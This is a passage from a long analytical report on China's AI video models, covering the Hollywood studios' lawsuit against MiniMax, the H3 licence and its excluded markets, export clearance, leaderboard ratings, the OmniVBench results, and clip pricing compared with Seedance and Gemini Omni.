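In April 2026 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. MiniMax argued that an American court had no authority over a Chinese company, and that "MiniMax" was a brand name, not a legal entity. Nanonoble argued that a character does not have separate copyright just because it appears in a registered film, and that the studios had not identified registrations for the characters, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026). The companies called the lawsuit "entirely artificial",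 according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al*.

Judge Stanley Blumenfeld rejected these arguments on 22 May. Neither defendant was based in an American state, so he considered their contacts with the country as a whole. He found that their application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was enough of a connection. On the characters, he relied on *DC Comics v. Towle*, a case about replica Batmobiles in which an appeals court held that copyright can protect distinctive elements of a work as well as the whole.

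The studios' lawyers had generated sample images with Hailuo, and the judge found that these made it plausible that the app readily produced infringing material. He also found that the advertising was enough to support the contributory claim. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported that both the direct and secondary claims could therefore go ahead.

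The ruling does not establish that MiniMax infringed anything, because at this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The defendants had not sought dismissal on fair-use grounds, the usual American defence for AI training, and can still raise that defence. By June the parties were heading towards discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence, which could include MiniMax's records of what it trained on. In August MiniMax still described the litigation as ongoing.

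A dispute in the studios' parallel case against Midjourney, an American image-generation company, could also affect MiniMax. In March the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement, and Midjourney wants to use that ruling to narrow the case against it. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If the studios are right, MiniMax's advertisements may hurt it more in court than Hailuo's ability to draw Spider-Man.

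### The dispute over Seedance 2.0

ByteDance faced similar complaints in February 2026. Soon after it released Seedance 2.0, an AI-generated clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop spread widely, and other users posted scenes with famous film characters. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, demanded that ByteDance stop, and Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter. ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards.

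CapCut's initial ban on pictures of real faces mainly protected actors, whose rights over their own likeness are separate from the studios' copyright. Blocking Spider-Man, who wears a mask, requires a filter that recognises the character. Caution about Hollywood may also explain why CapCut left the United States off its launch list for Seedance 2.5.

ByteDance could tighten the rules for Seedance 2.0 after release because the model is closed. MiniMax cannot do the same with copies of H3 that people have downloaded.

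### What the H3 licence allows

MiniMax released the downloadable part of H3 under its own Community License. The company granting the licence is Nanonoble, one of the two defendants in the studios' case, and Hong Kong law governs it. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* goes through the terms as they stood on 5 August. Atlas Cloud sells API access to H3, so it benefits if customers find the licence off-putting, but it cites the clauses by number:

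| Clause | What it means for users |
|---|---|
| I.5 | The licence does not cover the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea or the United States |
| III.1 | Anyone who passes on the model must pass on the licence with it |
| IV.1 | A business needs written permission once its commercial products and services bring in more than $20 million a year |
| IV.2 | A commercial product that uses H3 must display the name "MiniMax H3" prominently |
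| V.2 and V.5 | A company offering H3 to others must bind them to the rules, build safeguards against abuse and suspend repeat offenders |
| V.3 | Nobody may use H3 or its clips to improve another AI model |
| V.4 | Nobody may use or display the model or its clips outside the permitted territory |
| VI.1 | Users own the modified versions they make |
| VI.3, VI.4 and VII.2 | Users are responsible for their clips, must cover MiniMax's costs if someone sues over them, and get no warranty |

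Outside the four excluded markets, these terms are fairly generous. Hobbyists and businesses below the $20 million threshold can use H3 for free, retrain it and sell the videos they make. Clause V.4 is the most restrictive, because it applies to the finished clips as well as the software. An agency could legally make an advertisement in Singapore and then break the licence by showing it in Berlin.

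Sources conflict on who has to pay. In late August Comfy, the company behind the ComfyUI program, announced that it had become the only official reseller of commercial licences for H3. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) says that anyone who runs the model locally for business or client work needs a commercial licence. It mentions a $20 million threshold for MiniMax's music model but none for H3. Comfy's *Pricing* page lists licences from $5,000 a month for up to ten users.

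This contradicts clause IV.1 as Atlas Cloud describes it, unless MiniMax changed the terms after 5 August. Comfy makes money from selling licences, and the licence itself should count for more than a reseller's summary. A small business would still be wise to get the answer from MiniMax in writing.

### A studio in Seoul and a studio in Jakarta

Suppose two small studios, one in Seoul and one in Jakarta, each want to make a micro-drama with H3. Each has annual revenue of $1 million and plans 50 episodes of 90 seconds. If they generate every shot three times and keep the best version, each must generate 13,500 seconds of video.

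The Jakarta studio can download H3, retrain it on its own actors and sell the series in Indonesia. Under clause IV.1 it owes MiniMax nothing, although it has to pay for the computers. According to Comfy, however, it needs a licence that costs at least $5,000 a month. Either way, the Community License does not allow the studio to show the series in Korea, even if a Korean streaming service wants to buy it. Posting it on a website open to American viewers raises the same problem.

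The Seoul studio may not run the downloaded model. Renting a computer in Jakarta would not help, because the studio still could not show the clips in Korea. It can use the paid API instead. Atlas Cloud charged $0.14 per second in August, slightly more than MiniMax itself, so 13,500 seconds would cost $1,890. The Community License does not apply to clips from the API, so the studio can show the series in Seoul, Jakarta or Los Angeles. It therefore has more freedom over where to show its work than the studio in the permitted country.

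The Seoul studio cannot retrain the model on its actors through the API. If it buys directly from MiniMax, it must also accept terms that let the company use customers' material to improve its services, which could be a problem for an unreleased series. In return, MiniMax promises to defend API customers against patent and copyright claims, subject to several conditions. The promise does not cover trademarks or people's likenesses, so it would not help if the model put a famous logo on a shoe in the drama.

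The Seoul studio could also apply for a licence to run H3 itself. According to MiniMax's *Q&A About License*, the company reviews each applicant's planned use of the model and checks for suitable safeguards. But in the discussion below that document, MiniMax's head of developer relations told a user that applicants would "auto get access". If approval is automatic, the form does little to screen out misuse, though it does record the applicant's promises.

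Users also complained that the form was hosted on Feishu, ByteDance's office software. MiniMax said it would soon move the form to its own site. The form required a company name, and one user asked what a hobbyist without a company should enter.

### Why these four markets?

MiniMax says it excluded the United States because of the studios' lawsuit, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea because of changing rules on AI-generated video. It says the API can stay available everywhere because the company runs the servers and can enforce copyright, child-protection and safety rules. People who download the weights can remove such controls. One user in the same discussion, who had made an "uncensored" version of the competing model LTX, asked whether he could do the same to H3 and offer it on a website.

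MiniMax still sells hosted access to H3 in the United States, even though the studios sued over Hailuo, a service that it hosts and controls. This is a reason to doubt the lawsuit explanation, since MiniMax could have withdrawn the API too if it mainly wanted to avoid American lawsuits. But if a court orders MiniMax to stop generating Darth Vader, it can add a filter to its servers the same day, while it can't recall weights from thousands of computers. Letting Americans download the model during the case could also give the studios new examples of infringement to blame on MiniMax.

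Tencent (2025), the Chinese technology group, had already released its Hunyuan Image 3.0 model under a licence that excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. MiniMax excludes the same three and adds the United States, where Hollywood studios are suing it. Shinku, in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a discussion on Hugging Face, thought that H3 was probably the first model to exclude Americans. This evidence fits MiniMax's explanation for excluding the United States well. It also suggests that MiniMax may have taken the other three exclusions from existing Chinese practice rather than worked them out for H3.

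The regulatory explanation is weaker for the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. MiniMax is able to comply, since its *Terms & Policy* page provides a summary for M3, its language model. The Act also covers models sold through an API, so keeping the weights out of Europe would not exempt MiniMax if H3 counts as a general-purpose model. A summary for H3 would be more awkward, because the studios are trying to prove that MiniMax trained its video models on their films. The lawsuit may therefore also be part of the reason for the European exclusion, though MiniMax has not said so.

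MiniMax may also have wanted to push customers in rich countries towards paid products. Its licence deal with Comfy, announced only weeks after the release, gives this idea some support. Comfy describes its licences for local use as available globally and does not mention the excluded markets. If MiniMax considered local copies too risky for Americans, it would be odd to let a reseller sell them the right to run one, unless the paid contract adds safeguards.

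But the list of excluded countries doesn't fit a sales strategy well. It leaves out Japan, Canada and Australia, which are rich markets. The $20 million threshold already covers large companies everywhere. Excluding American and European hobbyists brings in little money and annoys the people most likely to build free tools for H3. Extra sales are more likely to be a side effect of the exclusions than the reason for them.

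National rivalry is an even weaker explanation for the exclusions, because it would give MiniMax no reason to keep selling the API to Americans or to treat South Korea and Britain differently from Japan.

### Clearance from China

MiniMax also has to follow China's rules on exporting technology. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or restricted, and companies have to register before they export a listed technology. Six days later, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that MiniMax and DeepSeek had completed the process and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). Neither company had confirmed the announcement.

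H3 may not have needed clearance. According to the same account, the draft rules apply to models that have more than 2 trillion parameters, were trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or are among the ten most capable in the world. H3 has 33 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of the first limit. It might count as one of the ten most capable models if officials rank video models separately. The proposed controls do not cover access through an API or an app, so China's draft distinguishes between hosted and downloadable models in much the same way as MiniMax's licence.

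The clearance gave Americans and Europeans no new rights. EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026) reports that the licence for H3-Image excludes the same four markets as H3's. MiniMax released H3-Image less than three weeks after the CCTV-linked post. In August, the company had described the restriction on H3 as "not yet" rather than "not ever", but three months later it applied the same restriction to a new product.

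### Can a licence stop downloads?

The licence does not physically prevent anyone from downloading H3. Hugging Face, an American company, hosts the files. By mid-August its counter showed 10.4 million downloads in a month for ComfyUI's repackaged copy alone. The number of people must be much smaller, because one person can download several files or the same file repeatedly, and automated systems also download them. The counter does not show which countries the downloads came from.

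Some of them probably came from the excluded markets. In *Fail forbidden trying to download minimax_h3_ref2va_pruned_fp8_scaled.safetensors*, a user in the United States reported that a download failed just before finishing. Another user recommended a download manager. A regional block would normally stop the download before it began, so this looks like a technical fault.

The licence affects businesses more than hobbyists. MiniMax is unlikely to take legal action against an American who makes clips for friends, but an advertising agency's clients ask which model it used and whether it had the right to use it, and a broadcaster or insurer may ask the same. One participant in MiniMax's licence discussion predicted that only companies would comply, because they would not want to take the risk. If so, the exclusion will do little to stop Americans from making Darth Vader videos at home, the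 use the studios object to, but it will prevent law-abiding firms from making commercials with their own products and actors. It may still help MiniMax in court, since the company can argue that it never gave Americans permission.

H3 is therefore open only in a loose sense. Developers in most of the world can run and change the model, but its licence discriminates between users and restricts what they do with it, which the usual definition of open-source software doesn't allow. The software-licence database ScanCode lists Tencent's similar licence as "source-available", a term for code that people can obtain but not use freely.

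DeepLearning.AI headlined its article on H3 *Minimax’s State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open*. A developer in the licence discussion complained that MiniMax had promoted H3 as open-weight without first making the restrictions clear, although many of the developers it was addressing could not legally use the model. The term "open weights" is accurate for a studio in Jakarta, but a studio in Seoul that downloads the same files still needs MiniMax's permission to run them.

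## How the models compare in rankings, tests and price

In June 2026, Chinese models were far ahead on the best-known ranking of AI video models. By mid-July, two weeks before MiniMax and ByteDance released H3 and Seedance 2.5, Google had caught up. Since then, viewers have mostly been split almost evenly between the best Chinese and American models. H3 was much cheaper than Seedance 2.5 at launch, though by less than some reports claimed. Google now charges slightly less than MiniMax at a similar resolution.

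### How votes become a rating

Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes how blind votes between pairs of clips become ratings. Software finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once. The gap between two models' ratings, d, gives the probability P that a viewer will prefer the higher-rated one:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

P is 50% with no gap, 64% with a gap of 100 points, 76% with 200 points and 91% with 400. Two models can be compared even if no evaluator has seen them side by side. If A wins 64% of votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A is about 200 points above C and should win 76% of votes against it.

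Small gaps mean very little. In April, Seedance 2.0 led the ranking for animating still images with sound by 1,182 points to 1,168 for HappyHorse-1.0, a model from Alibaba, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The gap is 14 points:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−14/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.923) = 0.52

Seedance 2.0 would therefore win about 52 votes in 100. It takes roughly 2,400 direct votes to distinguish a preference that slight from chance with 95% confidence. HappyHorse led three of the four rankings that Artificial Analysis published for generating video, so Seedance's narrow win in the fourth was not much of a lead.

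Artificial Analysis now counts only votes from evaluators it has screened. It requires them to let each clip play for at least eight seconds and asks them to wear headphones for clips with sound. About one in five text-to-video pairs is a check with an obvious answer, and Artificial Analysis throws out every vote from a session that fails these checks. It also evens out the volume so that no model wins by being louder.

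The ranking measures which model makes the more appealing short clip. The clips last ten seconds and play at no more than 1080p, so the ranking doesn't test H3's 2K stage or most of what ByteDance added in Seedance 2.5, such as 30-second takes and up to 50 references.

### Standings from June to November

On 16 June, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 were tied for first at 1,211 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, with every other model below 1,100. The best American model, Google's Veo 3.1, was 117 points behind, so either Chinese model would have won about 66% of votes against it. The Information had already reported in August 2025 that Chinese competitors were ahead of the American start-ups Runway and Luma.

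Google launched Gemini Omni Flash in May, but the June ranking did not yet include it. By about 17 July it was first in text-to-video with 1,240 points, ahead of Seedance 2.0 with 1,225, according to Hedra, a company that sells AI video tools.

H3 entered the rankings in early August. The Decoder reported that it was first in video editing, second in text-to-video and third in image-to-video, and that no open model had topped a video ranking before. Gemini Omni Flash was ahead of H3 in text-to-video, according to the Korean news report *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* (박, 2026). An American model was probably first in text-to-video, the most basic of the three tasks, when Bloomberg reported on 31 July that Chinese companies led the United States.

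Later in August, another Chinese model, Alibaba's Wan 3.0, replaced H3 at the top of the editing ranking with 1,189 points, according to Atlas Cloud, which sells access to such models.

On 24 August, the top three models in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* were Seedance 2.0 with 1,191 points, H3 with 1,184 and Gemini Omni Flash with 1,182. The fourth model, from xAI, was 71 points further back. Google led the version of the leaderboard without audio.

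Google did better on Arena, a separate ranking that also uses blind votes. On 7 September, Google had the top two places in text-to-video, with 1,515 and 1,511 points. Alibaba was third, ByteDance sixth and seventh, and H3 eighth.

The table compares the best Chinese and American models wherever both scores are known. The last column gives the share of votes that the Chinese model should win against the American one.

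| Date and task | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Chinese share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June, text-to-video | Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0, 1,211 | Veo 3.1, 1,094 | 66% |
| Mid-July, text-to-video | Seedance 2.0, 1,225 | Gemini Omni Flash, 1,240 | 48% |
| 24 August, image-to-video | Seedance 2.0, 1,191 | Gemini Omni Flash, 1,182 | 51% |
| 24 August, image-to-video without sound | H3, 1,346 | Gemini Omni Flash, 1,365 | 47% |
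| 7 September, text-to-video (Arena) | An Alibaba model, 1,494 | A Google model, 1,515 | 47% |
| 26 October, image-to-video | H3, 1,140 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, 1,132 | 51% |

By 30 September, a Chinese model, Wan 3.0, was first in text-to-video again, followed by Utopai X and Seedance 2.5, according to ifanr's *AI 视频榜全球第二，藏着一家新影视公司的野心* (2026). Utopai X was the highest-ranked model from an American company, a film studio in Mountain View, California. But Utopai made it by training H3 further, so the top two models both came at least partly from China.

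The most recent full ranking is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, as it stood on 26 October. It covers image-to-video with sound, and these were the top seven:

| Model | Maker's country | Rating | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 (768p) | China | 1,140 | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | Germany | 1,138 | $2.55 |
| Seedance 2.5 | China | 1,138 | $34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | United States | 1,132 | $9.12 |
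| Wan 3.0 | China | 1,127 | $12.00 |
| H3 Max, a model based on H3 | China | 1,125 | $5.76 |
| Seedance 2.0 | China | 1,121 | $22.45 |

Only 19 points separate first place from seventh, so H3 should win about 53% of votes against Seedance 2.0. Each rating has a margin of error of 15 to 18 points, and Artificial Analysis estimates that any of the top six could really be first. Seedance 2.5 was 17 points above its predecessor, so it should win about 52% of votes against it.

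These ratings are lower than August's because Artificial Analysis changed the model it uses as a reference. It used to fix an older ByteDance model at 1,000 and now gives that score to the 1080p version of Kling 3.0. Only gaps between models in the same table are meaningful. Seedance 2.0 fell from 1,191 to 1,121 between the two tables, but its lead over Kling 3.0 barely changed, from 119 points to 121.

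Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 was much further down, at 18th in October, and H3 should win 69% of votes against it. Kuaishou released the API for Kling 4.0 two days after the date of this table, and Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash the following week, so the table includes neither company's current model.

China's advantage is much clearer among models with open weights. On 25 November, H3 had 1,159 points in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Pika H3 Flex, which appears from its name to be an American adaptation of H3, came second. The best open model unrelated to H3, Israeli company Lightricks' LTX-2.5 Fast, was 220 points behind H3, which means H3 should win 78% of votes against it. The gap was almost the same for animating images, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Nvidia's open model, Cosmos3, came closer on the October image-to-video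 test without sound, where H3 should win about 61% of votes against it.

### Counting places in the top ten

In a Bloomberg Opinion column that also discusses robotics, Catherine Thorbecke pointed to the number of Chinese models in the top ten. The number depends on the ranking and the date:

| Ranking | Chinese models | American models | Others | Chinese companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
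| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video, 16 June | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video, 24 August | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Arena, text-to-video, 7 September | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video, 26 October | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Chinese models took most of the places in three of the four rankings and half in the other. A claim that they dominate the top ten is therefore roughly right, but the number of places is a poor measure of a lead.

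One problem is that a company can take several places with almost the same product. Four of the seven Chinese entries in June were Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 and Kling 3.0 Omni, each at two resolutions. If Kuaishou had sold only one resolution of each, the next two models in line, both American, would have taken the other two places.

The count also gives first and tenth place equal weight. Arena's top ten in September had more Chinese models than American ones, but Google's models ranked first and second. In August, three Chinese models and Google's Veo 3.1 were practically tied for seventh place on Artificial Analysis' image-to-video ranking, with 1,084 or 1,085 points. xAI's older model missed the top ten by eight points.

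Counting models can also understate a lead. The count included seven Chinese models in both June and August, but in June two of them were more than 100 points ahead of all other models, while in August the best was nine points ahead of Google's.

The count shows that China has more companies near the top than the United States, whose position at the very top depends heavily on Google. If one of the Chinese companies fell behind or left the market, as OpenAI did, customers could still choose from several other Chinese models of similar quality.

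### OmniVBench

Blind votes are a weak test of whether a model has used its reference material correctly. *OmniVBench* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 813 requests, each containing reference images, videos or both. Most of the researchers work for Tencent's online video business. Tencent has invested in Kling, which did not do especially well in the test.

The requests fall into seven groups:

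- Content: copy a person, an object or a place.
- Motion: copy an action or a camera movement, but not the person or place in the reference video.
- Style: copy the look of a picture, such as a painting technique.
- Structure: turn a line drawing, a rough storyboard or a grey 3D scene into a finished video.
- Narrative: follow a storyboard, retell a story or continue from the previous shot.
- Multi-content: combine several people, objects or places.
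- Cross-aspect: combine references of different kinds, such as one person's appearance and another's movement.

The prompts don't describe what is in the references, so a model can't complete the task from the text alone. Suppose a user supplies a photograph of a woman and a video of a man dancing, and asks for a video of the woman doing the dance on a beach. The checklist for this request would include separate questions about whether the face is hers, whether the steps match, whether she is wearing any of the man's clothing, and whether she is on a beach. People checked all 12,172 questions in the test before the researchers used them.

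Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored each video from 1 to 5 on how faithfully it reproduced the references, and from 1 to 3 on how well it followed the instructions. Three other automatic tools scored technical quality, appearance and physical plausibility. The researchers converted all the scores to a 100-point scale and gave references, instructions and video quality equal weight. The overall score is the average of the seven groups' scores.

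To check the automatic marking, three people rated the results for 100 of the requests. Their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.78 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Marking with checklists also matched human judgement better than asking Gemini for a single overall impression.

| Model | Content | Motion | Style | Structure | Narrative | Multi-content | Cross-aspect | Overall |
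|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 77.8 | 71.5 | 72.68 |
| MiniMax H3 | 78.9 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 72.4 | 72.41 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 79.0 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 70.91 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 75.9 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 70.89 |
| Gemini Omni | 75.0 | 62.3 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 70.76 |
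| Kling 3.0 Omni | 76.0 | 64.2 | 55.9 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 76.0 | 68.3 | 68.59 |
| Vidu Q2 Pro | 71.9 | 47.7 | 59.9 | 51.8 | 50.7 | 72.1 | 62.2 | 59.45 |
| Bernini | 69.3 | 55.9 | 50.6 | 69.4 | 42.0 | 60.3 | 51.0 | 56.95 |
| LoomVideo | 61.2 | 52.1 | 42.0 | 62.5 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 44.9 | 51.25 |
| UniVideo | 66.0 | 44.5 | 47.4 | 48.8 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 49.69 |
| OmniWeaving | 62.2 | 50.6 | 41.4 | 63.2 | 38.0 | 47.5 | 39.3 | 48.88 |

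The 0.27-point gap between Seedance 2.5 and H3 is too small to matter. Both were about two points ahead of Gemini Omni, which had the best scores for style and narrative. Gemini Omni came fifth even though the judge was also a Google model, which one might expect to favor it.

Seedance 2.5 improved most over its predecessor in structure, where its score rose five points. This fits ByteDance's emphasis on using a rough 3D scene to direct a shot. The model's scores for content and cross-aspect requests fell slightly.

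H3 was 15 points ahead of Bernini, the next best open model. However, Li and colleagues ran H3 with Context-IR, the prompt-rewriting system that MiniMax kept on its own servers, so someone who used only the downloaded files might get worse results. The test covers only visual references, so it doesn't show how well any model copies a voice or matches a song.

### Three prompts for H3 and Seedance 2.5

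Huxiu ran a much smaller comparison, giving H3 and Seedance 2.5 the same three tasks. Its testers concluded that H3 better understood what a finished film should look like, while Seedance 2.5 followed more of the director's instructions.

In the first prompt, a fox comes into the hall of a natural history museum at midnight, finds a Tyrannosaurus skeleton waking up and touches its nose. The prompt asked for an unbroken 15-second take with five camera movements, including a dive through the ribs of a hanging whale skeleton and a 270-degree circle around the two animals.

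H3 produced one continuous shot and kept the fox, the skeleton and the hall consistent throughout, with accurate reflections on the floor. But it left out the opening dive and filmed the fox from behind when the prompt asked for a side view. The fox never ran, and the whale at the end had its skin on.

Seedance 2.5 performed nearly all of the camera movements, and its fox ran. But it produced separate shots instead of the single take requested, and they didn't look like they came from the same museum. The stone columns disappeared from the final view, and several skeletons turned into living animals.

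The second task was a commercial for two canned drinks, in which the dancer printed on a can comes to life, performs and returns to the packaging. H3's version looked more like a real commercial, with polished lighting, a legible slogan, and can-opening and drum sounds that matched the picture. But the dancer didn't clearly perform the backward slide in the prompt, the blue ripples under his feet were missing, and the last shot showed the wrong can. Seedance 2.5 also failed at the slide, turning it into a few running steps, and its lighting was plainer. But it handled the change from printed figure to real dancer better and ended on the correct can.

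Both models failed the third task, a training video for a two-armed robot. The prompt asked for four camera views on one screen, all showing the robot pass a red cube from its right gripper to its left. The views had to match to within two frames, less than a tenth of a second. H3 showed the same angle four times. Seedance 2.5 showed different angles, but the robot and its movements had little to do with the prompt.

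The test conditions were not equal. Xiaoyunque, the tool that limited Seedance 2.5 to 720p, is an AI agent that may rewrite a prompt or divide it into shots before passing it on. That could explain why Seedance broke up a scene that was meant to be continuous. The testers also showed only one clip from each model per task, and a model can produce very different clips from the same prompt.

On OmniVBench, unlike in Huxiu's test, H3 followed instructions better than Seedance 2.5. Li and colleagues scored two aspects of this in each of the seven groups, and H3 scored higher on 13 of the 14. The largest gap was in meeting the user's requirements on narrative tasks, where H3 scored 89 and Seedance 2.5 scored 73. Most OmniVBench requests depend on using a reference correctly, while Huxiu's museum prompt packed a second-by-second list of camera movements into 15 seconds. Seedance 2.5 may be better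 at following that kind of list, but three prompts are too few to be sure.

### What a 15-second clip costs

MiniMax launched H3 at 0.8 yuan per second for 2K video, or 12 yuan for a 15-second clip. Outside China, the same clip cost $1.95, about 11% more at the exchange rate in Kuaishou's filing.

ByteDance's prices are harder to compare because it charges by the token. Seedance 2.5 costs 70 yuan per million tokens at 720p without reference video, according to 钛媒体. ByteDance's billing formula multiplies a clip's width, height and number of frames and divides the result by 1,024. For 15 seconds at 24 frames a second:

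1280 × 720 × 360 ÷ 1,024 = 324,000 tokens

324,000 × 70 ÷ 1,000,000 = 22.7 yuan

The table shows the price of a 15-second clip from each model, based on makers' API prices from August to November and an exchange rate of 6.82 yuan to the dollar. The Kling prices are for the generation before Kling 4.0.

| Model | 720p or 768p | 1080p | Higher resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash | 7 yuan (version 1.2) | 16 yuan (version 1.1) | – |
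| H3 | 8 yuan | – | 12 yuan (2K) |
| Vidu Q4 Preview | 9 yuan | 11 yuan | – |
| Kling | 14 yuan | 18 yuan | 45 yuan (4K) |
| Seedance 2.0 | 15 yuan | 38 yuan | – |
| Wan 3.0 | – | 20 yuan | – |
| Seedance 2.5 | 23 yuan | 58 yuan | – |

At the lowest resolution, H3 costs a little over a third as much as Seedance 2.5. A 30-second scene would cost about 16 yuan as two H3 clips and 45 yuan as a single Seedance take, though the H3 version would have a join in the middle.

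MiniMax's claim that H3 cost less than a third as much as mainstream models was reasonable for some competitors. Its 2K price was about 31% of Seedance 2.0's price at 1080p, 29% of Veo 3.1's price and 35% of Kling 3.0's August price. The 30% figure that also circulated is the same comparison, rounded. But the claim was wrong for Gemini Omni Flash, which cost $6.00 a minute in August, compared with $7.80 for H3, although Google's price was for a lower resolution.

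The claim that H3 costs one-twelfth as much as Seedance 2.5 is much less convincing. Open Source For You's *MiniMax Releases H3 Multimodal AI Model To Challenge Seedance 2.5* compared 0.8 yuan per second for H3 with 10 yuan for Seedance, but did not give a resolution for the Seedance price. By the calculation above, Seedance 2.5 costs about 1.5 yuan per second at 720p. At 1080p, it costs about 3.9 yuan per second, based on Artificial Analysis' price. A price of 10 yuan would be more plausible for 4K, which ByteDance did not sell until October. H3 at 2K therefore costs about half as much as Seedance 2.5 at 720p, or about a fifth as much as Seedance 2.5 at 1080p.

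### Price cuts since the launch

Several companies cut their prices in the months after H3 came out. Between Artificial Analysis' August and October tables, the price of Kling 3.0 at 1080p fell by half, from $20.16 to $10.08 a minute. Vidu Q3 Pro became 25% cheaper and Google's Veo 3.1 Fast 20% cheaper. 钛媒体 dates the cuts to H3's launch, though Kuaishou and Google may also have had other reasons.

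Shengshu released Vidu Q4 Preview on 8 October and advertised an introductory price starting at 0.09 yuan per second, or 1.35 yuan for a 15-second clip. The API price for animating an image was 0.6 yuan per second at 720p and 0.75 yuan at 1080p, close to the price of the previous version. A studio that budgeted for a series at the introductory rate could end up paying nearly seven times as much at 720p.

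In November, Google cut the price of Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash to $0.07 per second at 720p, while H3 still cost $0.08 at 768p late that month. Pika H3 Flex was cheaper than either at $0.035, and FLUX 3 Max had cost about $0.04 in October. Chinese models therefore no longer have a particular advantage on price, although Pika's model seems to be cheap partly because MiniMax released H3's weights.

ByteDance, by contrast, charges 52% more per token for Seedance 2.5 than it did for Seedance 2.0, which cost 46 yuan per million tokens. People in the micro-drama business told 钛媒体 that they can't afford the more capable models for every script, so they rank their scripts and use those models only for the best ones.

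A model that charges more per clip can cost less per usable clip if users discard fewer of its clips. The cost of a usable clip is the price divided by the share of clips good enough to keep. 钛媒体 cites a broker's estimate that up to 90% of Seedance 2.0's clips were usable on the first attempt, against an industry average of about 20%. At those rates, a usable 15-second clip at 720p would cost about 17 yuan from Seedance 2.0 and about 37 yuan from a model with the average rate and half the price.

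The 90% figure is a best case, and what counts as usable depends on the job. At the lowest resolution, Seedance 2.5 is better value than H3 only if its clips are usable nearly three times as often. If 30% of H3's clips were usable, about 83% of Seedance 2.5's would have to be. Seedance 2.5 might achieve that ratio on a difficult sequence of camera movements, but it can't on simple shots that H3 gets right more than half the time.

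## Why Chinese firms moved ahead, and whether it matters for robotics

Commentators usually attribute the strength of Chinese video models to the video libraries of apps such as TikTok, looser treatment of copyright, or demand from China's micro-drama industry. Some also expect a lead in video to carry over to robots and self-driving cars, but there is much less evidence for that.

### Short-video libraries

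The Financial Times argues that ByteDance and Kuaishou have an advantage because they own short-video platforms and can train their models on what users upload. Competitors can't easily copy this data because video is hard to scrape at scale. Tilly Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal, calls this a "data barrier" in *That Video on Your Phone Might Be Made in China AI*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026), a commentary from the American non-profit Asia Society, adds that the apps also record how people edit videos and which ones they prefer. Kuaishou's app averaged 409 million daily users in the second quarter of 2025, and they spent more than two hours a day on it.

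Nobody outside these companies has shown that the libraries account for the quality of their models. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that ByteDance has not disclosed what it trained Seedance 2.0 on. Pirate Wires' *Did China Just Smoke Hollywood?* (2026) calls data the deciding factor, but also says it is not yet known exactly how ByteDance built the model.

The explanation also fits some companies badly. Google owns YouTube, but its Veo 3.1 was well behind the best Chinese models in June. Meta owns Instagram, but had none of the top seven models in October's image-to-video ranking. MiniMax has no comparable platform, yet H3 was practically tied for first in that ranking. A huge video library may well help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a top model.

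ByteDance already had a vast library of videos from TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin, during the year or so when Kuaishou's Kling was ahead, which suggests that other causes helped its models improve. According to KrASIA, ByteDance then had two separate teams building video models, called PixelDance and Seaweed. New leaders reduced the competition between teams and chose a clearer technical direction, and Seedance came out of this reorganisation.

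Zhang also points out that short-video platforms have large amounts of labelled video, but those labels may be less useful than they seem, because a title or hashtag rarely describes how the camera moves. MiniMax used dedicated models to write long captions for H3's training material, and any company with videos and enough computing power can do the same. Data on users' preferences is harder to replace, but it may not show which videos look good, since someone might watch a video to the end for its joke rather than its lighting.

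### Copyright and content filters

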